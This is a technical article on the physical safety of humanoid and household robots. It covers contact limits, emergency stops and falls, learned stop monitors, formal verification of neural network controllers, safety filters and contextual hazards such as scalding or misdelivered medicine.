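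A robot can also combine the separation and contact rules. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) works out an example in which a 23.9 kg arm slows to 0.42 m/s when a person comes within 0.73 m. That is below the 0.50 m/s the contact formula allows, so a collision with the chest would be tolerable. According to the paper, the specification permits no contact with the head while the robot is moving. Engineers can usually keep an arm below head height in a factory, but in a living room a toddler's head is at about the height of a robot's hand.

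### Where the limits come from and whom they leave out

The contact limits are based on searches of the medical literature for injuries caused by mechanical force and on a study of pain at the University of Mainz, both described in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Zanella and colleagues report that the Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, pressing slowly until it began to hurt. Pain begins well before injury, so the limits should leave a margin before injury for people like the volunteers.

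The specification gets its limits for brief impacts, such as collisions, by multiplying its limits for slow pressure. A later DGUV report says that the existing limits "have never been verified by experiments with human subjects". Given the Mainz study, that seems too sweeping for the slow-pressure limits, but it is a fair criticism of the impact limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, also calls most of the limits preliminary. The DGUV report describes newer tests in which a pendulum struck over 100 volunteers and a probe pinched them. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, used the results to calculate replacement limits for all 29 places on the body. According to Zanella and colleagues, however, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the old methods and limits unchanged.

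None of these volunteers was a child, and the formula permits a higher speed when the person is lighter. If a toddler's chest counts as 10 kg instead of 40 kg and nothing else changes, the permitted speed of the 98 kg robot rises from 0.33 to 0.59 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily and the impact squashes it less. But the toddler is knocked backwards, and the formula doesn't account for the child's head hitting the floor. It also leaves out falls by frail people. A collision at 0.33 m/s pushes an adult's chest back at roughly 0.24 m/s. Most adults would absorb that with a small step, but someone unsteady on their feet might fall and break a hip, even though the robot had stayed within every contact limit.

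Crash tests give some direct evidence about children. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s. For the child, they estimated a 50% risk of serious injury to the chest, 20% to the neck and 14% to the head. The main danger to the adult was a broken shin, at 33%. Both also risked severe head injuries from hitting the ground. They calculated that an impact speed below 1.5 m/s would bring the injury risk from the impact itself under 5%. That speed is more than four times the contact limit for the 98 kg robot, and one injury in 20 collisions would be a poor standard for a robot in a home with a child. There appears to be no similar test with a dummy representing a frail person, so a maker that wants to sell to elderly customers has to justify its own lower limit.

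### Stopping a machine that has to balance

Every protection based on distance assumes that the robot can stop safely. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, recognises three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
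- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

For a factory arm with brakes in its joints, or a robot on four wheels, category 0 is a sensible last resort. It works even if the software has crashed, because the robot needs neither power nor computation to stay safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second. Without power, its knees and ankles give way and it falls. Category 1 just delays the fall, unless the robot sits or lies down before the power goes off. Only category 2 leaves it standing, but the standard doesn't allow category 2 for an emergency stop.

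Standing still is an active safe state for a humanoid robot, meaning that the robot needs power and control to maintain it. An emergency stop that cuts power, as used to make a factory arm safe, could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button.

The energy of the fall is easy to estimate. A robot that weighs 80 kg, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, has a potential energy of

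E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 J

In the contact model, an adult chest absorbs about 1.6 J when the force reaches the chest's 280 N limit. The fall releases about 450 times as much. The floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of this energy, but even 1% of it would be several times too much for a person underneath. The speed is also dangerous. If the robot topples like a stiff pole 1.8 m tall, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. A children's robot 1 m tall and weighing 15 kg would release about 74 J, still well above 1.6 J. Padding and low speed limit the harm from an ordinary bump but make little difference when an adult-sized robot falls.

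### The part of the stop that Siemens could not certify

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens measured how well existing safety methods work for a humanoid robot. They had a Unitree G1 carry a one-inch cube between two stations on a conveyor in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. The conveyor blocked most of the perimeter. They installed a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through, across the open side and added an emergency-stop button.

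The stop works in three steps. In the detection step, the curtain or button signals that the robot must stop. In the evaluation step, a safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, processes the signal and issues the stop command. In the reaction step, the command travels by radio to the robot, whose own software brings it to a balanced standstill. The radio protocol numbers and checks every message, and if messages stop arriving in time, the robot halts anyway. It can't move again until someone resets the system by hand.

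To show what certification would require, the authors cite failure rates from an existing Siemens design for the emergency stop of an ordinary machine.

| Step | Dangerous failures per hour in the ordinary design | Reaction to the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | – |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | – |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Ordinary machine: two monitored switches cut the power. Humanoid: balancing software halts the robot; no failure rate exists |
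| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | Humanoid: no total can be calculated |

The ordinary design comfortably meets performance level e, the highest grade, but these rates do not apply to the humanoid's workspace. Ding and colleagues say engineers could use the same methods to assess the detection and evaluation steps there, but would have to recalculate the rates for the devices installed in that workspace, which they have not yet done.

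The reaction step is a harder problem. In the ordinary design, two switches perform this step, a simple job that engineers have tested over millions of cycles. In the humanoid, Unitree's proprietary balancing software has to do it, and nobody has established how often that software fails or what share of its faults the robot would detect. The paper describes installing a standard industrial controller program on the robot to give the stop command a well-defined point of arrival, but the program runs on the G1's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating. The paper concludes that no performance level can be claimed for the complete robot.

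Even a perfect stop command can cause a fall if it comes at the wrong moment. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first, and braking too hard may tip it over. The mechanical stop alone took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds in measurements, and the reported worst case from the broken beam to standstill is about 1.1 seconds. That total assumes the typical radio link delay. With the longest delay the link permits before it triggers a stop, the total rises to nearly 1.3 seconds. A walking person covers 2 m in that time, and the robot's whole workspace is only 1.5 m across.

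The team tested what happens when the radio link fails by interrupting it in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna, with three trials of each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging for a prototype, but 12 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20% per stop. The team has yet to test for nuisance stops or measure stopping distance at different speeds.

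Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to a category 1 stop. But because the robot stays powered while it stands, the halt better fits the definition of category 2, so the present rules would not accept it as an emergency stop. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard for robots that can lose their balance and expects to publish it in mid-2028.

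### How makers try to avoid the fall

The simplest way to reduce the risk of falling is to replace the legs with a wheeled base. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robots' battery and electronics in the base to keep the weight low, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the robot "will not fall". Cutting the power is then a safe response again, because the robot doesn't need power to stay upright, and the failure rates of ordinary switches apply. But a wheeled robot can still tip if it is tall or someone shoves it. A steady push of about 170 N at a height of 1.4 m would tip a 98 kg robot whose wheels stand 25 cm either side of its centre, and many adults can push that hard. A wide base helps on the street, but it may not fit through a bathroom door, and wheels don't climb stairs. Hangzhou's choice of wheels for traffic robots is a good one,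 because on level ground legs add a hazard with no obvious benefit.

Neura Robotics, a German company, keeps the legs but tries to control the fall. Its 4NE1 humanoid weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), the same as the robot in the energy calculation. The founder told the newspaper that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep the fall within a small circle instead of an area almost two metres long, and the folding joints could absorb some of the 706 J. It wouldn't protect a toddler holding the robot's leg. The method also has to work on a robot that already has a fault, and the newspaper's report includes no measurements of where the robot lands or how hard.

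1X reduces the energy instead. NEO's motors move its joints by pulling on tendons, which allows lighter limbs that give way more easily when pushed. The lower moving mass makes a blow from the arm much milder. A fall still involves the full 30 kg. With a centre of mass at 0.8 m, its energy is about 235 J, a third of that for the 80 kg robot but about 150 times the chest limit. Cobot, another Californian company, combines both approaches in wheeled robots that move at walking speed and have a modest grip.

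### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for predicting whether a robot can still stop safely. In an emergency, a fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a standing pose. A neural network, the monitor, continuously estimates whether the fallback would succeed from the robot's present position. If the estimate falls too low, the monitor triggers the stop before it is too late to stop safely. The researchers trained the monitor by recording a G1 robot at work, copying moments from the recordings into a simulator and running the fallback from each to see whether the robot fell or hit something.

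In a test on five new recordings of the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of the moments from which a stop would fail. It also wrongly rejected 30% of the moments from which a stop would succeed, so the robot would often stop unnecessarily. Most failed stops in this task happened because the arms hit something while the legs stood still, so the results are weak evidence about falls. In simulation, raising the floor friction reduced the share of dangerous moments the monitor identified from 88.8% to 74.7%. A kitchen mat or a rubber floor could have the same effect.

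Sun and colleagues also claim that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2, a reliability grade comparable to performance level d, because a stricter setting caught over 99% of dangerous moments in simulation. However, for a safety function in regular use, SIL 2 requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A percentage of correct predictions cannot be converted into a failure rate per hour without knowing how often dangerous moments occur. If the robot encountered one every hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, the monitor would fail about once every 160 hours.

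In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a stopping controller that does not depend on the robot's task. Two networks estimate whether a stop is still possible. One uses past attempts to estimate the probability of success, and the other uses the robot's height, tilt and speed to estimate how close it is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both networks have indicated that a stop is possible for the last five readings, a tenth of a second in all. Otherwise it lets its joints go soft and sinks to the ground.

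In simulation, the controller successfully stopped a G1 in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from human movements it had not seen in training. Success was much less likely at speeds above 2 to 3 m/s. Among cases in which the robot was going to fall, the two networks wrongly approved a stop in 3.89% of those with familiar movements and 18.5% of those with unfamiliar ones. The increase is due to distribution shift, and unfamiliar movements will be common in a home.

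The researchers then ran five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. Between one and three stops in 30 failed on each of the three easiest movements, and 28 failed on the hardest. Nobody logged the robot's posture, so the researchers inferred the falls from the output of the same two networks, which makes the counts less reliable than counts from video would have been. When the networks correctly predict that a stop is impossible, the robot still falls, only more softly.

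Researchers have hardly measured how softly a falling robot lands on a person. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid to turn and stretch out an arm as it falls, and tested this in over 5,000 simulated falls, but the aim was to protect the robot's head and hands, and the arm could land on a child. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes real falls by a humanoid with a protective covering, including some after it lost power. The covering reduced the area of the robot's surface where pressure exceeded 10 megapascals from 674.8 cm² to 142.6 cm², and the robot kept working. The limit for brief contact with a person's chest is about 2.4 megapascals.

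## Proving and enforcing limits on a learned controller

Padding, weak motors and speed caps reduce the harm a bad movement can do. Engineers can also try to prevent the movement itself. Before the robot is deployed, they can try to prove that its learned policy never produces certain outputs. They can also add a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes while the robot runs and changes or blocks any that would break a stated limit.

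### Proving a property before use

A proof covers a whole range of inputs, rather than one at a time as a test does. The engineer specifies the range and an output that must not occur, and a program called a verifier looks for an input in the range that produces that output. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the guarantee covers every input in the range, including those nobody has tested. Some programs only search for a bad input, which engineers call falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives a weaker guarantee, because a search can miss a bad input.

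Many verifiers use bound propagation, which sends ranges instead of single numbers through the network's arithmetic. An invented network shows how this works. Its two inputs are the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the speed r that the main controller requests, and its output y is the speed the robot will use. The hidden layer has two units, and each turns a negative result into zero:

h₁ = max(0, d + r)

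h₂ = max(0, r − d)

y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂

The engineer wants to prove that when the obstacle is 0.4 to 0.6 m away, the robot never goes faster than 0.75 m/s, whatever speed between 0 and 1 m/s the main controller requests.

| Quantity | All requests, 0 to 1 m/s | Requests of 0 to 0.8 m/s | Requests of 0.8 to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| r − d | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
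| h₂ | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| y | −0.1 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The upper bound on y combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂. Over the full range of requests it is 0.8 m/s, so the proof fails. But the network can't produce 0.8 m/s, because h₁ reaches 1.6 only when the request is 1 m/s, and h₂ is zero only when the request is no greater than the distance, which is at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.6 m/s. The only error that overly wide bounds can cause is a failure to prove a true property. Splitting the range of requests at 0.8 m/s gives a bound of 0.7 m/s in both parts, which completes the proof.

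Verifiers for real networks use tighter bounds and many more splits. The winner of this year's competition for such tools, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers, which keeps some of the information that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Splitting takes the most computation because each hidden unit can be either at zero or above it, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out most of them in large groups, but nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large network.

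### How large a network verifiers can handle

The competition's test problems indicate the sizes of network that researchers try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs the property covers |
|---|---|---|
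| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 numbers describing the aircraft |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One photograph, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Recognition of indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by about 0.01 mm or turned by about 0.00025° |
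| Large image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with between one pixel and all of them slightly changed |

The number of parameters alone is misleading, because the largest networks have the narrowest properties. The aircraft properties cover whole regions of possible encounters. Each property for the 138-million-parameter classifier covers only tiny changes to a single photograph, and would not cover a photograph of the same object from another angle. The camera movement in the indoor problems is also tiny, at 0.01 mm, a distance that a home robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers in about seven millionths of a second.

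The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, can fail to reach an answer even on modest networks. One of the competition's organisers trained six image classifiers specifically to resist small changes to the image, then gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. One of the classifiers labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% against changes of 2/255. Vision-language-action models are much larger than these classifiers. Even a small one can have 256 million parameters, and it outputs movements rather than labels from a list.

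A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Because verifiers can have bugs, the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include artificial problems with known answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written mostly with an AI coding assistant over two months. Anyone who relied on it for a safety claim would need to know how its makers checked the code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's processor rounds its results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

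### Why "no person is ever hit" is hard to express in pixels

In the small network, "the obstacle is 0.4 to 0.6 m away" is a condition on one number. A policy that works from a camera receives pixel values instead, and a colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them. To express "a person is within half a metre" as a condition on those values, engineers would have to describe exactly every combination that shows a person that close, including someone crawling, wearing a raincoat or standing half behind a door. Nobody can write that description, which would amount to a perfect person detector.

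One way to simplify verification is to replace the camera with a second network. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in which a generator network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then has to consider ranges of five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover rain on the lens if the generator never learned to draw it. The pictures are also at most 64 pixels on a side.

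"Hit" is also hard to specify, because a policy outputs joint positions, and whether these lead to a collision depends on what the person does over the next second. Manganaris and colleagues describe formal languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually", in which "always no contact" can be written in a few symbols. The statement applies to a sequence of states, each labelled as contact or no contact. To prove it, engineers need a model of how the robot and the person get from one state to the next, and the real robot needs sensors to determine which state it is in. In practice, engineers prove something narrower, such as "if the measured distance ahead is under 0.2 m, the network never outputs a command to go forward".

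### Checking each action while the robot runs

Since verifiers can't handle a large policy as a whole, engineers often leave the policy unproved and check its actions instead. In a common arrangement, the learned policy normally moves the robot, and a much simpler backup controller, which engineers can analyse fully, does one thing, such as braking. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

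The switch to the backup controller has to happen before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s towards a wall 0.25 m away, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.2 m to stop. One more action at full speed would use 0.1 m and leave only 0.15 m, so the backup must take over now. Falling is hard to calculate, so the monitors for humanoid robots described earlier use a trained network to decide when to switch. Their decisions therefore have an error rate instead of a proof.

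Reachability analysis replaces such an estimate by calculating every position the robot and the person could reach. If a sensor locates a person to within 5 cm and the person moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, then half a second later they must be within 0.85 m of the measured position. The filter uses the robot's planned path and the largest error its motors make in following it to calculate the space the robot could occupy. If the two regions don't overlap at any moment before the robot has stopped, the moving robot can't hit the person. The minimum separation distance depends on the same quantities, but the filter uses the robot's planned path, so a robot moving away from someone can pass closer to them.

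A predictive safety filter looks for the smallest change that makes the policy's action safe. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

where u_policy is the action the policy proposed and u is the action the robot will take. The filter may choose u only if it can also find a plan of further actions that stays within every limit and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. In the example of the wall, the backup controller would brake fully. A predictive filter could slow the robot to 0.85 m/s over the next tenth of a second, since this leaves about 16 cm and the robot would then need only 14 cm to stop. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of the previous one. Solving this problem many times a second takes a lot of computing, especially for a robot with many joints.

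### A barrier around the person

A control barrier function reduces the calculation to a single number, h, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. It is positive when the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

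Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, the distance is now 1.1 m, and α is 1 per second. Then h is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 m, and the distance may shrink by at most 0.6 m/s. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at that speed, but the permitted speed falls as it gets closer. If the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, after one second h is 0.6 × e⁻¹ = 0.22 m and the permitted speed is 0.22 m/s. The robot therefore slows down smoothly and never comes closer than 0.5 m.

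If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks by 1.6 m/s even when the robot stands still. To reduce this to 0.6 m/s, the robot must retreat at 1.0 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, or it can't move backwards that fast, no action meets the filter's condition. With the robot standing still, the person would be inside the 0.5 m limit in less than 0.4 seconds. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the robot does in this case. For a wheeled robot, stopping is usually the best choice, since walking into a stationary machine tends to hurt less than being struck by a moving one.

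The choice of α must also suit the robot's brakes. With α at 3 per second, the same robot could approach a still person at 1.8 m/s. At a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², it would then need 0.65 m to stop but have only 0.6 m. It would break the limit despite satisfying the condition at first, because it can't slow down as fast as the formula requires. A sound barrier function for a real robot therefore has to include its speed as well as its distance.

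For a machine with many joints, engineers may not be able to write h by hand. Some researchers train a network to calculate h and then use a verifier to check that the condition can hold in every state. The safety certificates in the competition are of this kind, and they use two to six numbers to describe the robot. NEO has 75 independent ways of moving, so describing its posture and motion would take at least 150 numbers.

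### Braking without leaving the planned path

A filter can prevent a collision and still leave the robot unable to do its job. If it pushes the arm sideways to avoid a hand, the arm may end up in a position that never occurred in training, and the policy may be unable to continue from there. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) address this distribution shift with a filter that changes the robot's speed but not its path. They designed it for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by refining random numbers in steps.

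The filter turns this sequence into a smooth path and checks it up to 1,000 times a second. Each check covers the next small piece of the path followed by a complete stop along the same path. If reachability analysis shows that this combined motion is safe, the robot carries out the next piece. If not, it follows the most recently verified stop. If the robot starts in a safe state, it always has a verified stop available.

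The researchers tested the filter on a robot arm in tasks close to a person. Each row of the table covers 30 trials. A moment counts as unsafe if the arm could hit the person with more energy than the task allows, whether or not it touched anyone. For the sorting task, the arm had to be still whenever contact was possible.

| Task | Finished without the filter | Finished with the filter | Time in an unsafe state without the filter |
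|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a person's hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with a vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth and withdrawing it | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The team recorded no unsafe moments with the filter on, but every trial without it had some, which is strong evidence that copying human demonstrations does not by itself make a policy safe around a moving person. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, though the researchers also tried the task with a real person.

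The researchers compared the path-keeping filter with one version of a barrier function, which pushes the arm away from the person. In the sorting task, the arm finished 80% of trials with the filter and 43% with the barrier function. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, it finished an average of 4% of trials with the barrier function and 69% or 72% with the filter, depending on whether the filter allowed gentle contact. A standard controller with no protection finished 91% of the simulated trials. Most of that loss remained when the filter's safety checks were switched off, with a success rate of 70%. The researchers attribute it to small errors in converting the policy's movements into joint angles. A maker who adopted the method would have to accept the loss or fix the conversion.

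The method suits an arm on a fixed base because, unlike a walking robot with one foot in the air, the arm can stop anywhere on its path and stay there. The filter also can't steer the arm around a stationary obstacle, so if someone leaves a chair in the arm's path, the arm waits until they move it.

### Verifying only the part that chooses the action

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, combine proof before use with checks during use. They split the policy into a large network and a small one. The large network summarises the camera images and the instruction as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network uses this list and readings from separate safety sensors to choose the action. It has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 parameters, which is small enough for a verifier to analyse.

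The proof has to hold for every possible list of numbers from the large network, so it remains valid even if that network's output is completely wrong about the room. For indoor driving, the safety sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and the rules concern 11 distances spread across the front of the robot. For example, if the readings straight ahead are 0.2 m or less, the small network must not output a command to drive forward.

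The verifier divides the possible inputs into a region where it can certify that the controller follows the rules and a region where it can't. While the robot runs, it carries out the controller's actions directly in the certified region. In the other region, a shield checks each action against the rules and replaces it if it would break them.

In a test on a real wheeled robot, a Stretch 2, in a 2.5 by 1.8 m space, the verifier certified 77.1% of the volume of possible inputs. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided, though 18 episodes are too few to rule out a substantial collision rate. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in five of 18 episodes (27.8%). The shield was active in 7.8% of steps. In simulation, with a vision-language-action model as the large network, the shield eliminated collisions but lowered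 the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in the worked example, because the verifier samples points and its result is only probabilistic. For the real robot, the target was 97.6% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. The robot could still break a rule in more than 0.5% of its steps, because it visits some inputs more often than others. Corsi and colleagues bound this rate by multiplying the 0.5% by the certified share and by how concentrated the robot's visits are. If the robot spent time in some small region at 100 times the average density, this bound would guarantee only that violations stay below about 39% of steps. The trial suggests the actual rate could be far lower, but the proof alone would not establish that.

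The rules also don't account for moving people. They take effect at 0.2 m, whereas in the barrier example the robot had to retreat from an approaching person at 1.1 m. To reduce noise, the real robot averaged its last three to five scans at about ten scans a second, so part of a reading could be 0.4 seconds old. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time. The 11 directions are also 18° apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at a distance of 0.2 m, wide enough to miss a chair leg. The results support the claim that the robot can avoid walls and large obstacles at low speed, but not yet that it can avoid a toddler.

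### A guarantee about finishing the task

Researchers also use "safety" for something that does not involve people. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, propose an "execution guarantee" for robots that learn from demonstrations: the policy will succeed at its highest rate as long as the robot stays within a certain region.

To find the region, the researchers slightly vary the positions in the demonstrations. They keep a new position if the robot's camera would have the goal in view from there and if the computer-generated image of that view resembles the training images. A recovery controller then steers the arm back whenever it is about to leave the region. This relies on Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a system stays inside a region if, at every point of the edge, its motion points inwards or along the edge. The barrier condition gives the same requirement when h = 0.

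In a real candy-sorting task, two policies succeeded in 50 to 70% of trials without the recovery controller and 82 to 87% with it. When the researchers disturbed the arm or added unfamiliar objects, success was 42 to 58% without recovery and 79 to 84% with it. These gains are useful, and a robot that stays in familiar situations probably behaves more predictably. But the guaranteed region depends only on whether the goal is visible and recognisable. If someone puts a hand between the arm and the candy without hiding the candy, the robot can hit the hand without leaving the region.

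The published formula for the recovery controller also has its inequality reversed, so at the edge of the region it would permit only motion outwards or along the edge. Since the results are good, this is probably a misprint rather than an error in the program, but an assessor would have to check the code before relying on the guarantee.

### What the guarantees depend on

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only if the stated criteria, the estimate of the robot's situation and the assumptions about motion match the real task. A guarantee that a robot won't strike a person therefore assumes that the criteria define a strike correctly, that the robot's estimate of where the person is is accurate, and that both the robot and the person move as predicted.

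The filter can protect a person only if the robot has detected them. All the distance calculations above start from a measured position, so they give the robot no region to avoid around a person it has missed. In the earlier example, even a perfect filter would not help when the home robot's software misses the toddler.

The model of motion must also be right. Römer and colleagues assume known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, and on errors in measuring the person's position and following the planned path. A running child can exceed the filter's assumed speed, which is also a problem for the minimum separation distance. Engineers can assume a higher speed, but then the robot stops more often. The model must also account for the robot stopping more slowly when its brakes are worn, the floor is wet or it is carrying a heavy load.

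A safe action must exist at every moment. In the barrier example, a person can remove the last safe action by walking towards a robot with its back to a wall. A filter that plans ahead can avoid some of these situations, for instance by keeping the robot out of narrow corners when people are near, but it can't avoid all of them in a crowd or a small bathroom. For a robot on legs, even standing still is safe only while its balance control works.

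Finally, every command to the motors must pass through the filter, including commands from remote control, stored movements and the maker's test modes. A filter attached only to the learned policy would not have helped in Xiangyang or Cupertino, where the movements came from an operator and a stored dance. The filter should also run on separate hardware, because a fault that crashes the policy's computer could otherwise disable the filter.

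### Whether the problem has only moved to perception

With these methods, the learned policy no longer needs to be right, but the system that detects people does. That system is often a neural network with the same weaknesses as the policy. If a filter gets people's positions from a learned camera system, a proof about the filter adds little protection for a child the system fails to detect.

Engineers reply that the safety function can have its own sensors, which don't need to recognise anything. A safety-rated laser scanner stops the robot if any object comes closer than a set distance or if the scanner detects a fault in itself. Such scanners for industrial vehicles commonly reach performance level d. The light curtain in Siemens's humanoid workspace works on the same principle. Neither device has to tell a child from a chair, so a recognition error can't disable either of them.

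The trial by Corsi and colleagues partly supports this reply. In one failure, the robot's position estimate was wrong and it lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the shield used only the LiDAR. However, Corsi and colleagues do not describe that LiDAR as safety-rated, and their software treats a missing reading as 3 m of free space. Laser light can fail to return from a shiny or very dark surface, so an object right in front of the robot could register as open floor. A safety-rated system would have to stop when data is missing.

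Separate sensing works best for a slow machine on wheels. A scanner near the ground and a brake could support the claim that the 98 kg traffic robot's wheels will stop before it reaches anyone standing in the scanner's view, whatever the learned software does. The claim would need tests in rain and strong sunlight, and a child running at the robot could still collide with it. The brake would also keep the robot stationary for much of its time on a busy pavement.

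The reply is weaker for a home robot with arms. A typical scanner covers a single flat layer, so it can miss a hand reaching over a worktop or a head above the layer. On a walking robot, the layer tilts with every step. Several depth sensors can cover more, but the robot still has to come close to people to be useful. To hand someone a cup, it must let a hand approach while keeping clear of a face, so it again needs recognition to tell them apart. It also needs recognition to detect hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a glass left too close to the edge of a table.

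## Checking that the robot recognises dangerous situations

A contextual hazard is a danger that depends on what things are and how they relate. A robot can cause a fire by putting a metal cup in a microwave and pressing start. It can scald a four-year-old by handing her a mug of just-boiled water with the same gentle movement it would use to hand the mug to her father. It can poison one grandparent by bringing them the other's heart tablets. The robot can do all of this while staying within every limit on speed, distance and force, because those limits don't take account of what the cup is made of, how hot the water is or whose tablets they are.

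*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass jug near the edge of the table. The usual protections don't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the full jug weighs 1.5 kg and stands 8 cm from the edge, the cord has 10 cm of slack, and the robot has to carry the lamp 30 cm outwards from the table. After 10 cm the cord goes tight, and the other 20 cm pulls the jug over the edge. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a pull of about 6 N slides the jug, which is less than a twentieth of the 140 N that the contact limits allow against an adult's chest. A collision check would not detect the danger either, because the arm can stay half a metre from the jug throughout.

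The robot may not notice the cord, or it may notice the cord but not predict that the jug will move. It may also predict this but fail to limit how far the lamp can go. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user. If it still can't tell, it should act in a way that is safe in both cases, such as leaving the lamp where it is.

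### Whether the rule fits and whether a safe response remains

Tsai and colleagues distinguish two properties of a protection. *Protection validity* means that the rules in force still express the safety requirement, given the current situation and what has already happened. *Protection viability* means that the robot still has a way to obey those rules. "Keep the arm 10 cm from the jug" stops being valid when the cord catches, because the robot can obey it and still break the jug. A protection can stop being viable even when the rule is correct, since the robot may have no way to obey it once the jug is tipping over the edge and both of the robot's hands are on the lamp.

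They describe three ways a protection can fail. The robot can misread the situation, as with the lamp. It can have missing or outdated information about earlier events. Or it can react too late for any response to be safe.

Tsai and colleagues give an example of outdated information in which a robot has used a dark cloth to wipe up paint. Something interrupts the robot while it is rinsing the cloth, and later someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still holds paint, and the robot's task record may list it as cleaned. They argue that the robot should still not use the cloth until it has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. The same principle applies to medicine. The tablets, the table and the patient look the same at one o'clock whether or not he took his noon dose, so a robot that has lost track should ask before giving him another.

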